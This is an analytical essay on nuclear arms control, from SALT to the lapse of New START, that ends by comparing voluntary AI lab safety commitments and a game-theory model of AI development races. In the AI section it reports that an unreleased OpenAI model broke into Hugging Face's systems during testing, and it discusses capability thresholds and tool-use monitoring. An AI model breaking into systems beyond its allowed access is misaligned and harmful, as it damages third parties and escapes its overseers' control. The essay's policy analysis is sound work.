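The experience of SALT does not appear to have been enough to produce deep cuts. The definitions, satellites, commission and negotiators were all available in the early 1980s, but the INF talks, which opened in 1981, and the START talks, which opened in 1982, produced no treaty during Ronald Reagan's first term. The Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks in 1983. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty less than three years later.

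The Foreign Policy Research Institute praises the SALT experts but gives Gorbachev most of the credit, saying he understood that the Soviet build-up was bankrupting the economy and turning the rest of the world against Moscow. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, agrees that changed relations under Gorbachev made the INF Treaty possible, but also suggests that Reagan's decision in May 1986 to abandon the SALT limits helped. The timing is poor evidence for this, because Gorbachev had already proposed in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000.

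Economic trouble explains the nuclear cuts less well than it first seems. Destroying existing missiles saves little money, and large armies cost far more to maintain. Bunn observed in 1990 that governments were cutting conventional forces faster than negotiators could agree on cuts, but had made few cuts to long-range nuclear forces without an agreement. This suggests that they still wanted something in return for giving those up. He added that budget-cutters tend to choose the most expensive weapons, which are not always the most dangerous. A government trying only to save money would have had no particular reason to halve its heavy missiles.

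Deep cuts in conventional forces evidently did not require a decade of modest treaties first. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had discussed troop cuts in central Europe since 1973 without agreeing on any. New talks opened in March 1989, and in November 1990 they produced the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty, which eliminated tens of thousands of tanks, guns, aircraft and other weapons. No equivalent of SALT had come before it. An incrementalist can reply that the INF Treaty did, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, notes that it served as an example for the 1990 treaty. But the INF Treaty was itself a product of the Gorbachev years.

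The INF Treaty did not need many of the technical rules worked out in SALT either. Because its limit was zero, the two sides did not have to agree on how many warheads each missile carried. START did need those rules, and it still took nine years to negotiate. Bush and Gorbachev signed it on 31 July 1991, less than three weeks before hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved, leaving its long-range weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

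This is the best argument for the incrementalists. If their groundwork saved even six months, it may have decided whether there was a START treaty with the Soviet Union at all. A later deal with Russia was possible, since Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed a second START treaty in January 1993, but they could work from the first one. Political change made the cuts possible, and SALT probably helped governments agree on a detailed treaty before the opportunity passed.

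### Where the warheads went

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83 percent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*) to an estimated 12,187 by January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Most of the fall happened in the 1990s, though officials often credit recent arms control agreements.

INF and START explain only part of the fall in warhead numbers. Neither treaty required anyone to dismantle a warhead, and close to half of the fall seems to have come from Soviet weapons that START did not cover. Trachtenberg reports estimates of more than 40,000 Soviet warheads in the mid-1980s and a little over 10,000 long-range ones later in the decade. That leaves roughly 30,000 others, mostly for shorter-range or defensive use. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia now has 1,794 of these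 in its military stockpile.

The INF Treaty affected only a small share of these weapons. In autumn 1991 Bush and Gorbachev made parallel promises to withdraw most of the rest, without a treaty or inspections. Dodge objects that Russia did not reciprocate the American cuts. Russia may not have kept every promise, and nobody could check, but if today's estimates are even roughly right, it got rid of the great majority of its weapons of this kind.

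The total number of nuclear warheads is now barely falling, and only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outnumber the ones being dismantled.

### Gray's paradox

Some critics think that even arms control's successes mattered little. In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control had never worked and could not work. Agreements must be, in the words of the book's jacket, "either impossible or unimportant". In Gray's view, states arm because they have political quarrels, and the worse the quarrel, the less willing they are to give up weapons that might decide it. They will agree to limits when the quarrel fades, but by then the limits hardly matter.

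Cold War history supports much of this. Dwight Eisenhower lost his chance of a test ban when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the start of SALT, and the invasion of Afghanistan ended the effort to ratify SALT II. Even Williams, who wants more arms control, concedes that it reflects geopolitics more than it shapes it.

Gray's paradox confuses wanting to fight with being in danger of fighting. Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to nuclear war in October 1962, though neither wanted one, and they agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty the following summer. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks fear from the crisis may have pushed them to agree. Jervis argued that rivals have common as well as conflicting interests, perhaps especially in military matters. Gray could answer that the test ban was unimportant, but his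 argument is hard to refute unless he says in advance what would count as an important agreement.

Weapons can also be part of what countries quarrel about. Gray, quoted in the CSBA paper, wrote that countries arm for various reasons, "but they do not fight because they are armed". Schelling and Halperin had already answered a similar objection in 1961, arguing that there was "a feedback" between armed forces and the conflicts that produced them. For example, Cameron, drawing on earlier historians, argues that Khrushchev put pressure on West Berlin largely because he feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. The test ban was part of a political settlement, not a substitute for one. The treaty made it harder for West Germany to get those weapons, and the talks around it produced an unwritten bargain in which West Germany stayed non-nuclear and the Soviets left West Berlin alone.

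Cameron defends SALT on similar grounds. He thinks it helped the superpowers contain threats to the balance between them, while continued American modernization reassured allies who might otherwise have wanted their own nuclear weapons. This defence doesn't depend on the cuts that came later, but it won't satisfy disarmers, because it treats new American weapons as part of the bargain.

Bunn offered another answer to Gray just as the Cold War was ending. He argued that if relations can get worse again, governments should use the good years to make reversals difficult. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged several gestures of restraint in 1963 and 1964, but by 1990 only the test ban, which they had signed and ratified, was left. Reagan could abandon the unratified SALT II with moderate political damage, but he failed to undo the ABM Treaty. START also supports Bunn's argument, since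 it stayed in force until December 2009, more than a year after Russia invaded Georgia. Such protection is limited, though, because George W. Bush needed to give only six months' notice to leave the ABM Treaty.

### Promises and results

Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official until 2019, compares what American governments promised from arms control with what they got. In 1979 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators that SALT II would "slow the momentum of Soviet strategic programs". Supporters of New START said in 2010 that it would lead to further cuts, but Russia then refused to negotiate any. Trachtenberg also notes that the agreements did not save money.

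He is right that officials oversold the treaties. But a treaty can fall short of its sponsors' promises and still be better than none, and his comparison does not test for that. His complaint about START has the same weakness. Both arsenals had grown since 1982, so returning to that year's level was a real cut from 1991, though much smaller than the cuts Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed.

One of his comparisons is misleading. He writes that the United States has cut its stockpile by more than 75 percent since the end of the Cold War, and that Russia has not followed a similar path. Russia has cut its total by more than 85 percent, based on his own figure for the Soviet peak and the current estimate of about 5,420 Russian warheads. His point about modernization is better supported, because Russia was replacing its long-range weapons while the United States put off replacing its own.

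### Why hawks and disarmers agree that it failed

Trachtenberg's complaints about SALT closely resemble Alva Myrdal's. Both writers say that the agreements let arsenals grow and gave the public false comfort, and both object to the promises of new weapons that came with the agreements. Trachtenberg's reason for this last objection is that the United States later bought too few of those weapons, while disarmers such as Myrdal object that governments bought too many.

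They draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about what causes war, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* would predict. Disarmers blame the arsenals and the institutions behind them, while Gray and his followers blame hostile governments. In a 1984 passage that Dodge quotes, Gray wrote that the United States had "no interest in achieving a tolerably even balance of forces" with the Soviet Union. He cared about how much freedom of action each side would have in a conflict. By that standard, an agreement on equal numbers was a mistake even if both sides obeyed it.

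Dodge also quotes Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, who said of the Soviets in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". She takes this as evidence against American restraint. An incrementalist could use the same remark to argue for negotiation, because if the Soviets would not respond to voluntary restraint, the United States needed verifiable limits on both sides. A hawk can reply that the Soviets would accept only limits that barely constrained them, and the high SALT ceilings are good evidence for that.

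Incrementalists reply to disarmers that nobody has shown a faster route. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union was building its own bomb and had no interest. For most of the next decade the two sides exchanged plans for complete disarmament that the Foreign Policy Research Institute dismisses as empty propaganda. Disarmers can reply, probably correctly, that those plans failed because neither government meant them seriously, but that is also a reason to doubt that bolder proposals would have done better in 1972.

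The years since 1991 are harder for incrementalists to explain. If each agreement makes a deeper one more likely, the successes of INF and START should have led to a long series of further cuts. The second START treaty never took effect. New START followed in 2010, but there has been no further treaty since, although both governments had far more experience of inspections and counting rules than Nixon and Brezhnev did. Williams suggests treating a period like this as preparation, as the 1970s and early 1980s turned out to be, so that negotiators are ready when politics improves. This may be good advice, but it is hard to test, because any number of years without an agreement can count as preparation for the next one.

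## What happened when limits were removed

Defenders and critics of arms control disagree about what would have happened without the treaties. Several treaties have since ended, which allows a rough check. A country should build more after a limit ends if the limit was holding it back, but should change little if the limit only matched what it already planned to build.

### Why this test can mislead

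Suppose a country has 1,000 launchers under a ceiling of 1,000. It wants 1,500, but its factories can make only 50 a year. One year after the treaty ends it has 1,050, and foreign analysts may not notice the increase. Anyone who assessed the treaty's effect at that point would wrongly conclude that the ceiling had never mattered.

A country may also build more for reasons unrelated to the treaty, such as a war or the rise of a third power. Or both sides may keep to the old limit informally, as Washington and Moscow did after the Interim Agreement expired in 1977.

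Growth after a treaty ends does not prove that the treaty restrained anyone for most of its life. Governments tend to leave treaties once they want what the treaties forbid, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty in 2002. A lack of growth doesn't prove that the limits were useless either, because long-lived limits shape plans, and a navy that designs its submarines to fit a treaty will still have those submarines decades after it ends.

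### SALT II after 1986

In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base decisions about its forces on the SALT limits, and blamed Soviet violations. The country first exceeded the limits on 28 November, when the air force put cruise missiles on its 131st B-52 and broke the combined ceiling of 1,320 on missiles with MIRVs and bombers with cruise missiles. Moscow said it would keep to the limits for the time being.

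The two governments later exchanged detailed data for START. Sorted into SALT II's categories, their forces in September 1990 were:

| SALT II limit | Ceiling | US | Soviet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers | 2,250 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 | 1,222 | 1,200 |
| Land-based missiles with MIRVs | 820 | 550 | 744 |

The two treaties' counting rules differ too slightly to hide a large build-up. The United States was 22 missiles over the MIRV limit, whereas Rich and Pike had projected an excess of about 160 by the early 1990s. The Soviet total was four launchers lower than in 1979.

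The Soviet Union had exactly 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, the most that SALT II allowed. A critic can say that the ceilings had been close to both sides' plans all along, but an exact match is hard to explain by chance, and Moscow was probably still observing the limit. The figures also help with the earlier puzzle of why it had stopped at 818 such missiles on land. By 1990 it had fewer on land and more at sea, so the combined limit was probably the one that mattered by then.

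Both governments were also negotiating START, so neither had much reason to build missiles that it might soon have to destroy. The end of SALT II is a weak test because the United States barely used its new freedom and the Soviet Union apparently chose not to use its own.

### The INF Treaty after 2019

The INF Treaty banned a class of missiles entirely, so any new missile of that class counts as growth. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. It had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and the Kremlin had denied the accusation. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia has since fired the 9M729 at Ukraine.

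Both countries then did things that the treaty had forbidden. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after leaving, and later sent launchers for such missiles to Asia. In November 2024 Russia used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine. Kristensen and Korda report that it carries at least six re-entry vehicles, which can be nuclear or conventional. In August 2025 Russia dropped its promise not to be the first to deploy missiles of this class, and it appears to have deployed the Oreshnik in Belarus that December.

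The treaty therefore held back some weapons, at least by the end. But if the American accusation was right, Russia had started building these missiles before the treaty ended, and this helped cause the withdrawal. The war in Ukraine has also given Russia a reason to want the missiles that is unrelated to the treaty.

The nuclear build-up has been small so far. The new American missiles carry conventional warheads. Around 2020, US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, but Kristensen and colleagues find that the increase has not happened.

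### What New START limited

New START is the best of the three tests, because its final date was fixed in advance and neither side chose the moment by walking out. (They did choose not to replace it.) The table sets its limits beside the last figures that each government declared:

| | Limit | US, March 2023 | Russia, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,419 | 1,549 |
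| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 662 | 540 |
| Launchers and bombers, including non-deployed ones | 800 | 800 | 759 |

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile, and that inspectors could check this at short notice. The treaty counted a bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20, and it did not limit warheads in storage. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in inspections and data exchanges in protest at American support for Ukraine, and the United States later stopped sharing its data.

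Russia was one warhead below the treaty's limit but had 160 fewer deployed missiles and bombers than it was allowed. It was already under the missile and bomber limit before the treaty was signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States had room for 131 more warheads but no more launchers. It had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 submarines to get down to the limit of 800 launchers. If the limits were restraining either country in 2026, removing them should have led Russia to start adding warheads and the United States to start reopening tubes.

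### How fast each side could add warheads

Both countries can load stored warheads onto their existing missiles and bombers, which specialists call uploading. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox, 2026), a paper for the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates the maximum number of warheads for each part of their forces. Its figures include weapons stored at bomber bases, so they do not match the treaty's count.

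| | Time needed | US now | US maximum | Russia now | Russia maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | weeks | 300 | 780 | 200 | 586 |
| Submarines | months | 970 | 1,920 | 640 | 992 |
| Land-based missiles | years | 400 | 800 | 878 | 1,254 |
| Total | | 1,670 | 3,500 | 1,718 | 2,832 |

Neither side is likely to go that far. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the United States would more realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, about half of Knox's figure. If every missile carried eight warheads, a president could not order a small strike. Loading live bombs onto aircraft raises the risk of accidents and theft.

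The estimates for Russia are less certain. Kristensen and colleagues repeat an earlier calculation that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent. By their own count for March 2026, Russia had about 810 strategic warheads in storage and 1,796 deployed, enough for an increase of about 45 percent. Some of the analysts Knox cites think Russia could add thousands, because it can make new warheads far faster than the United States.

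Experts disagree about who would win a race to load more warheads onto existing missiles. The United States has more warheads in reserve. But according to Liang, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told senators in February that Moscow could quickly pull ahead if Washington ignored Russia's offer to keep the limits.

Adding warheads would take longest on the land-based missiles, and it would also be most dangerous there. The United States now has 400 of these missiles with one warhead each, and about half could carry three. If they carried more warheads, an enemy would have more to gain from hitting their silos first, for the reasons stability theorists gave in the 1960s.

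### What the two governments have done since February

The day New START expired, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian officials in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping to the limits for another six months. The Kremlin confirmed the discussion, but Washington did not. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described this as a reported handshake deal "not to do anything drastic". Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that he had reason to believe the United States was in no hurry to exceed the limits.

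American officials have avoided making promises. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said on 6 February that the country could use its stored warheads "if directed by the president". Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, rejected the Russian offer and called New START a "bad deal". In July Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told the state outlet Sputnik that the treaty had lapsed because Washington was ready to use this spare capacity. The six months ended in August with no talks under way. On the anniversary, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) blamed Washington for refusing dialogue.

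At the Shenzhen summit in November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three already hold such a dialogue with Britain and France, and that it has produced no tangible results on arms control since 2010. The paper calls on all five countries to freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to their existing missiles.

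The submarine tubes are the clearest evidence of what the United States has done. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to start reopening them after 1 March 2026. Yet in October Andrea Howard, a navy officer, wrote in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (2026) that only 20 tubes per submarine were operational. She was arguing for more tubes, so she had no reason to understate the number.

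The fleet will get smaller under current plans. The navy intends to replace its 14 submarines with at least 12 new ones of 16 tubes each, which would reduce its tubes from 280 to 192. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told senators in March that he would keep arguing for more, according to Defense One (2026). The treaty's launcher limit would therefore have mattered less as the new submarines arrived. But both countries planned their modernization programmes assuming that New START's levels would last, so the treaty may be part of the reason the planned fleet is small.

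### Whether Russia had already broken the limits

*After New START America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy* quotes a post in which Trump, declining to extend New START, wrote that it was "being grossly violated". If Russia had already gone well past the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads, the limit had stopped working before it expired, and we could learn little from its removal.

The main source for this accusation is a State Department report from January 2025, which is worded much more mildly. The department judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. It also had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale that year. The department relied on satellites and other intelligence because American inspectors could not inspect the sites.

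A small excess could easily have been accidental. Between September 2013 and March 2014, Russia's declared count rose by 112 warheads because of temporary changes in which launchers were in service. A country that is one warhead below a limit can cross it by loading a new submarine before emptying an old one. Russia says it has kept within the limits, and according to Kristensen and colleagues, it appears to have done so.

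Trump's phrase is easier to defend if he meant the inspections. Russia stopped them, and the United States formally found that this violated the treaty. Stopping them also left a lasting gap in the evidence about what happens when limits are removed, because nobody outside Russia now knows how many warheads its missiles carry.

### China

Many Americans who opposed an extension were more concerned about China than about Russia. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) published an argument that the limits were "no longer relevant" because China was expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any country had in over half a century.

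Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. China has more launchers for land-based long-range missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. But its stockpile is about a sixth the size of the American one and a seventh the size of the Russian one. China says the two larger powers must cut their arsenals first, and in February it declined to join disarmament talks "at this stage".

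American pressure for more warheads had been building for years before New START expired. In 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended options for a larger force, and in June 2024 a Biden adviser, Pranay Vaddi, said the country might need to deploy more warheads in the coming years. If the United States does deploy more, China will be a large part of the reason. The end of New START would still matter because it removed the legal barrier to a large increase, but it would not be the motive.

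### What ten months can show

Bombers can take on more weapons in weeks, and American submarines can in about six months, so both countries have had time to add hundreds of warheads. There are no reports that either has, so it is unlikely that either government was just waiting for the limit to end before adding more. The evidence is better for the United States, where Congress and the press follow the programme closely. Russian crews could have added some warheads to submarines in port without outsiders finding out.

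The published estimates can't settle whether Russia has begun a build-up. The Federation of American Scientists' estimate of Russia's deployed warheads rose from 1,718 in 2025 to 1,796 in March 2026. Kristensen and Korda, who also work on that estimate, attribute most of the recent rise in the world's deployed warheads to a reassessment of Russian deployments and to new Chinese and Indian deployments. Their estimate of Russia's shorter-range weapons rose by about 300 in the same period, largely because U.S. Strategic Command had published a figure. If Russia did deploy another 100 or 200 warheads, the increase would be hard to distinguish from revisions of that size.

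Ten months is also far too short to produce land-based missiles or new submarines. The first of the new American submarines should arrive in 2028, and Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. In May, it made its first known successful flight in four years. Even a government that had decided in February to build as much as possible would have little to show for it yet.

The larger problem is that the limits have not completely gone. Russia says it is still observing them on condition that the United States does, and the United States has so far acted as if it were. If each is holding back because the other is, the limits are still restraining both without a treaty, but the result would look the same if neither wanted more warheads this year. Putin's offer covered only one year, and he has said Russia will consider in 2027 whether to continue.

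## Company safety commitments and the race between AI developers

From the start, the companies that build frontier AI have relied on promises that no treaty requires them to keep and no inspectors verify, like Russia's promise to observe New START's limits. The companies write most of the limits themselves and can usually change them.

### The White House, Seoul and Paris

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. They promised, among other things, to look for dangerous flaws in their models before release and to protect the models' weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. This resembles an arms control ceiling set above existing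 forces, except that any company that stayed in the race would soon build a model the promises covered.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further than the governments' declarations. They agreed to say what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. They had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their policies. Writing from Paris, Peter Wildeford listed new or updated policies from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, so the Seoul promise mostly matched what they were already doing. It probably had more effect on the other companies.

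Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked in 2025 whether companies had kept their promises to the White House. They turned the eight promises into a detailed scoring guide and graded 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero, though some of those may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. A larger limitation is that a company with a high score may have promised only what it would have done anyway, which is the same problem Downs, Rocke and Barsoom saw in treaty compliance.

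### One threshold, from definition to consequence

Under most company policies, the company describes a dangerous ability, checks whether its models have it, and adds safeguards if they do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies this to AI that automates research and development, above all research on AI itself. Such a system could speed up progress so much that other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, arrive before anyone is ready.

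Anthropic will consider this capability threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress runs at double its normal pace, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial reason. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not be enough to reach that pace, because twice the work doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

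To judge whether progress has doubled, staff have to compare the measured trend with an estimate of what would have happened without AI's help, because no single test can settle the question. Historians of SALT face the same problem. In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than double. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unpublished version of that assessment and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its models at that date was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

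On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement.

The policy now calls for Anthropic to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own models. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and risk reports that at least one outside reviewer examines. It recommends further measures for the industry as a whole, including security likely to stop even well-resourced attackers, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The measures it plans for itself do not include halting training until the safeguards are ready.

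Outside checks also depend on Anthropic's cooperation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had at least seen that evidence, whereas satellites could not show what was inside a Soviet missile. But the public has to rely on METR's interpretation of it, and METR was quite uncertain.

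### Thresholds that moved

The pause was once central to the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that in the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, replacing this commitment with the current division between company plans and industry-wide recommendations. Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research.

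Several other revisions also came when a threshold or standard was about to matter:

| Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An early level of ability to survive and spread without human help now leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Anthropic had decided that this level didn't justify the stronger safeguards |
| 14 May 2025 | The stronger security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Anthropic first applied the standard to a model eight days later |
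| 24 February 2026 | The unconditional commitment to pause goes | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that ruling out its research threshold was becoming increasingly difficult |
| 2 April 2026 | "Doubling" now clearly means overall progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the earlier wording ambiguous |
| 8 July 2026 | A steady or slowing pace of progress does not count, however much AI contributes to it | METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by 15 July |

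All five changes either made the policy easier to satisfy or settled an ambiguity in favor of the easier reading. But Anthropic also added a weapons threshold in 2025, and in April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its directors, demand external reviews. The reasons it gives for its changes are also respectable. People who write thresholds for technology that doesn't exist yet will get some of them wrong, and a company that could never correct them would probably write fewer. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of changes that it once finished a round of tests three days late and then doubled the permitted interval to six months, because it considered rushed tests to be worse tests.

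The November announcement counts against the most cynical reading, on which Anthropic would always find a reason to say that it had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic relied on expectations when it could have waited for clearer data. But by then, crossing the threshold had much milder consequences for the company than it would have had under the old policy. Leaving the ABM Treaty required six months' notice, whereas Anthropic needs only its board's approval to change its policy and can publish the new text on the day it takes effect.

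### A threshold that slowed development

OpenAI provides better evidence that a threshold can restrain a company. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The first version, from December 2023, had four levels, but *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* points out that the lower two had little practical effect. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like these. The thresholds, like the Vladivostok ceilings, therefore began above what already existed.

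OpenAI's safety framework required the company to "halt further development" if a model became Critical in cybersecurity, until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, 16 months after the framework appeared, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let other work continue. By 18 August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*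 confirmed that the model was Critical and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

This was less than a full halt. OpenAI could reply that in early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that it had specified safeguards by the time it confirmed that level. Critics had seen the problem a year earlier, when *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not said what safeguards a Critical model would need. As a result, OpenAI had to work out many of them under pressure.

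Some of the slowdown happened because a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately afterwards. But it adopted its strictest security for all work on Astra, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools, specifically because of the model's possible Critical rating. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covers. The company would probably not have accepted all of this then without the threshold. There is little evidence this direct that SALT ceilings changed anyone's behaviour.

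Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI then decided to rewrite the framework because its models were reaching levels that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the text. Whether this was a sensible update or another loosened threshold depends on what the new version requires.

The break-in also shows a gap similar to the missing limit on MIRVs. The White House promises focused on tests before release, and under OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, most protections against misuse must be in place only before outsiders can use a model. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model, and that its chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what it could do. There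 is little sign that the commitments pushed companies to use dangerous models internally, since companies would want their best models for their own research anyway. As with MIRVs, the case that the commitments failed to cover a danger is much stronger than the case that they pushed companies toward it.

### When rivals do not hold back

Anthropic explained its February rewrite as a response to competition. It argued that if one developer stops while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

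Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case for the model's safety. Neither situation covers a close race with one careless rival. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it justifies going ahead mainly by citing risks that rivals already create, its board and the Trust must both approve.

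Other companies have similar clauses. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommends some measures for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

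Conditional restraint was normal in arms control too, although these clauses are easy to read as ways out of the commitments. Schelling put his hopes in it, and Russia offers it now. The AI companies lack a way to tell whether the condition holds. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which of its own scenarios applies.

### Why a pledge needs a punishment

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model that helps to distinguish a useful condition from an excuse. Two developers race for a prize worth 10,000 units. A safe developer needs 100 rounds to win it and pays 1 unit a round for precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing for precautions and works one and a half times as fast, but may cause a disaster and lose everything it has earned. The two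 also share 4 units of ordinary income each round, in proportion to their speed.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Two safe developers split the prize, which gives each 50 units a round, plus 2 of income minus 1 for precautions, or 51. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time. That is worth 152.4 units a round with its income, but it has only a 40 percent chance of keeping them, so it can expect about 61. The other results follow in the same way:

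| Average gain per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer | 61 | 31 |

Each developer gets a higher payoff by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, but if both cut corners, they get 31 each instead of the 51 they would get if both were careful. At this speed advantage, Han and colleagues find such a conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, fear of disaster is enough to keep developers careful, while below it both get higher payoffs by racing.

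The model can also include a pledge. Some developers will sign it and work safely if their rival signs too. They race against anyone who refuses and punish anyone who signs and then cheats. In one version, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and slows the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins the prize. A developer facing such a rival gets 51 by keeping the pledge, 31 by refusing it, and less than 2 by cheating. Without the punishment, cheating would again bring 61, more than keeping the pledge.

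Han and colleagues then let a population of 100 simulated developers copy the strategies with the highest payoffs. Pledges reduced unsafe work over most of the range where there was a conflict, whether rivals or an outside institution punished those who cheated. Some cheating persisted when punishing it lowered the punisher's own payoff too much.

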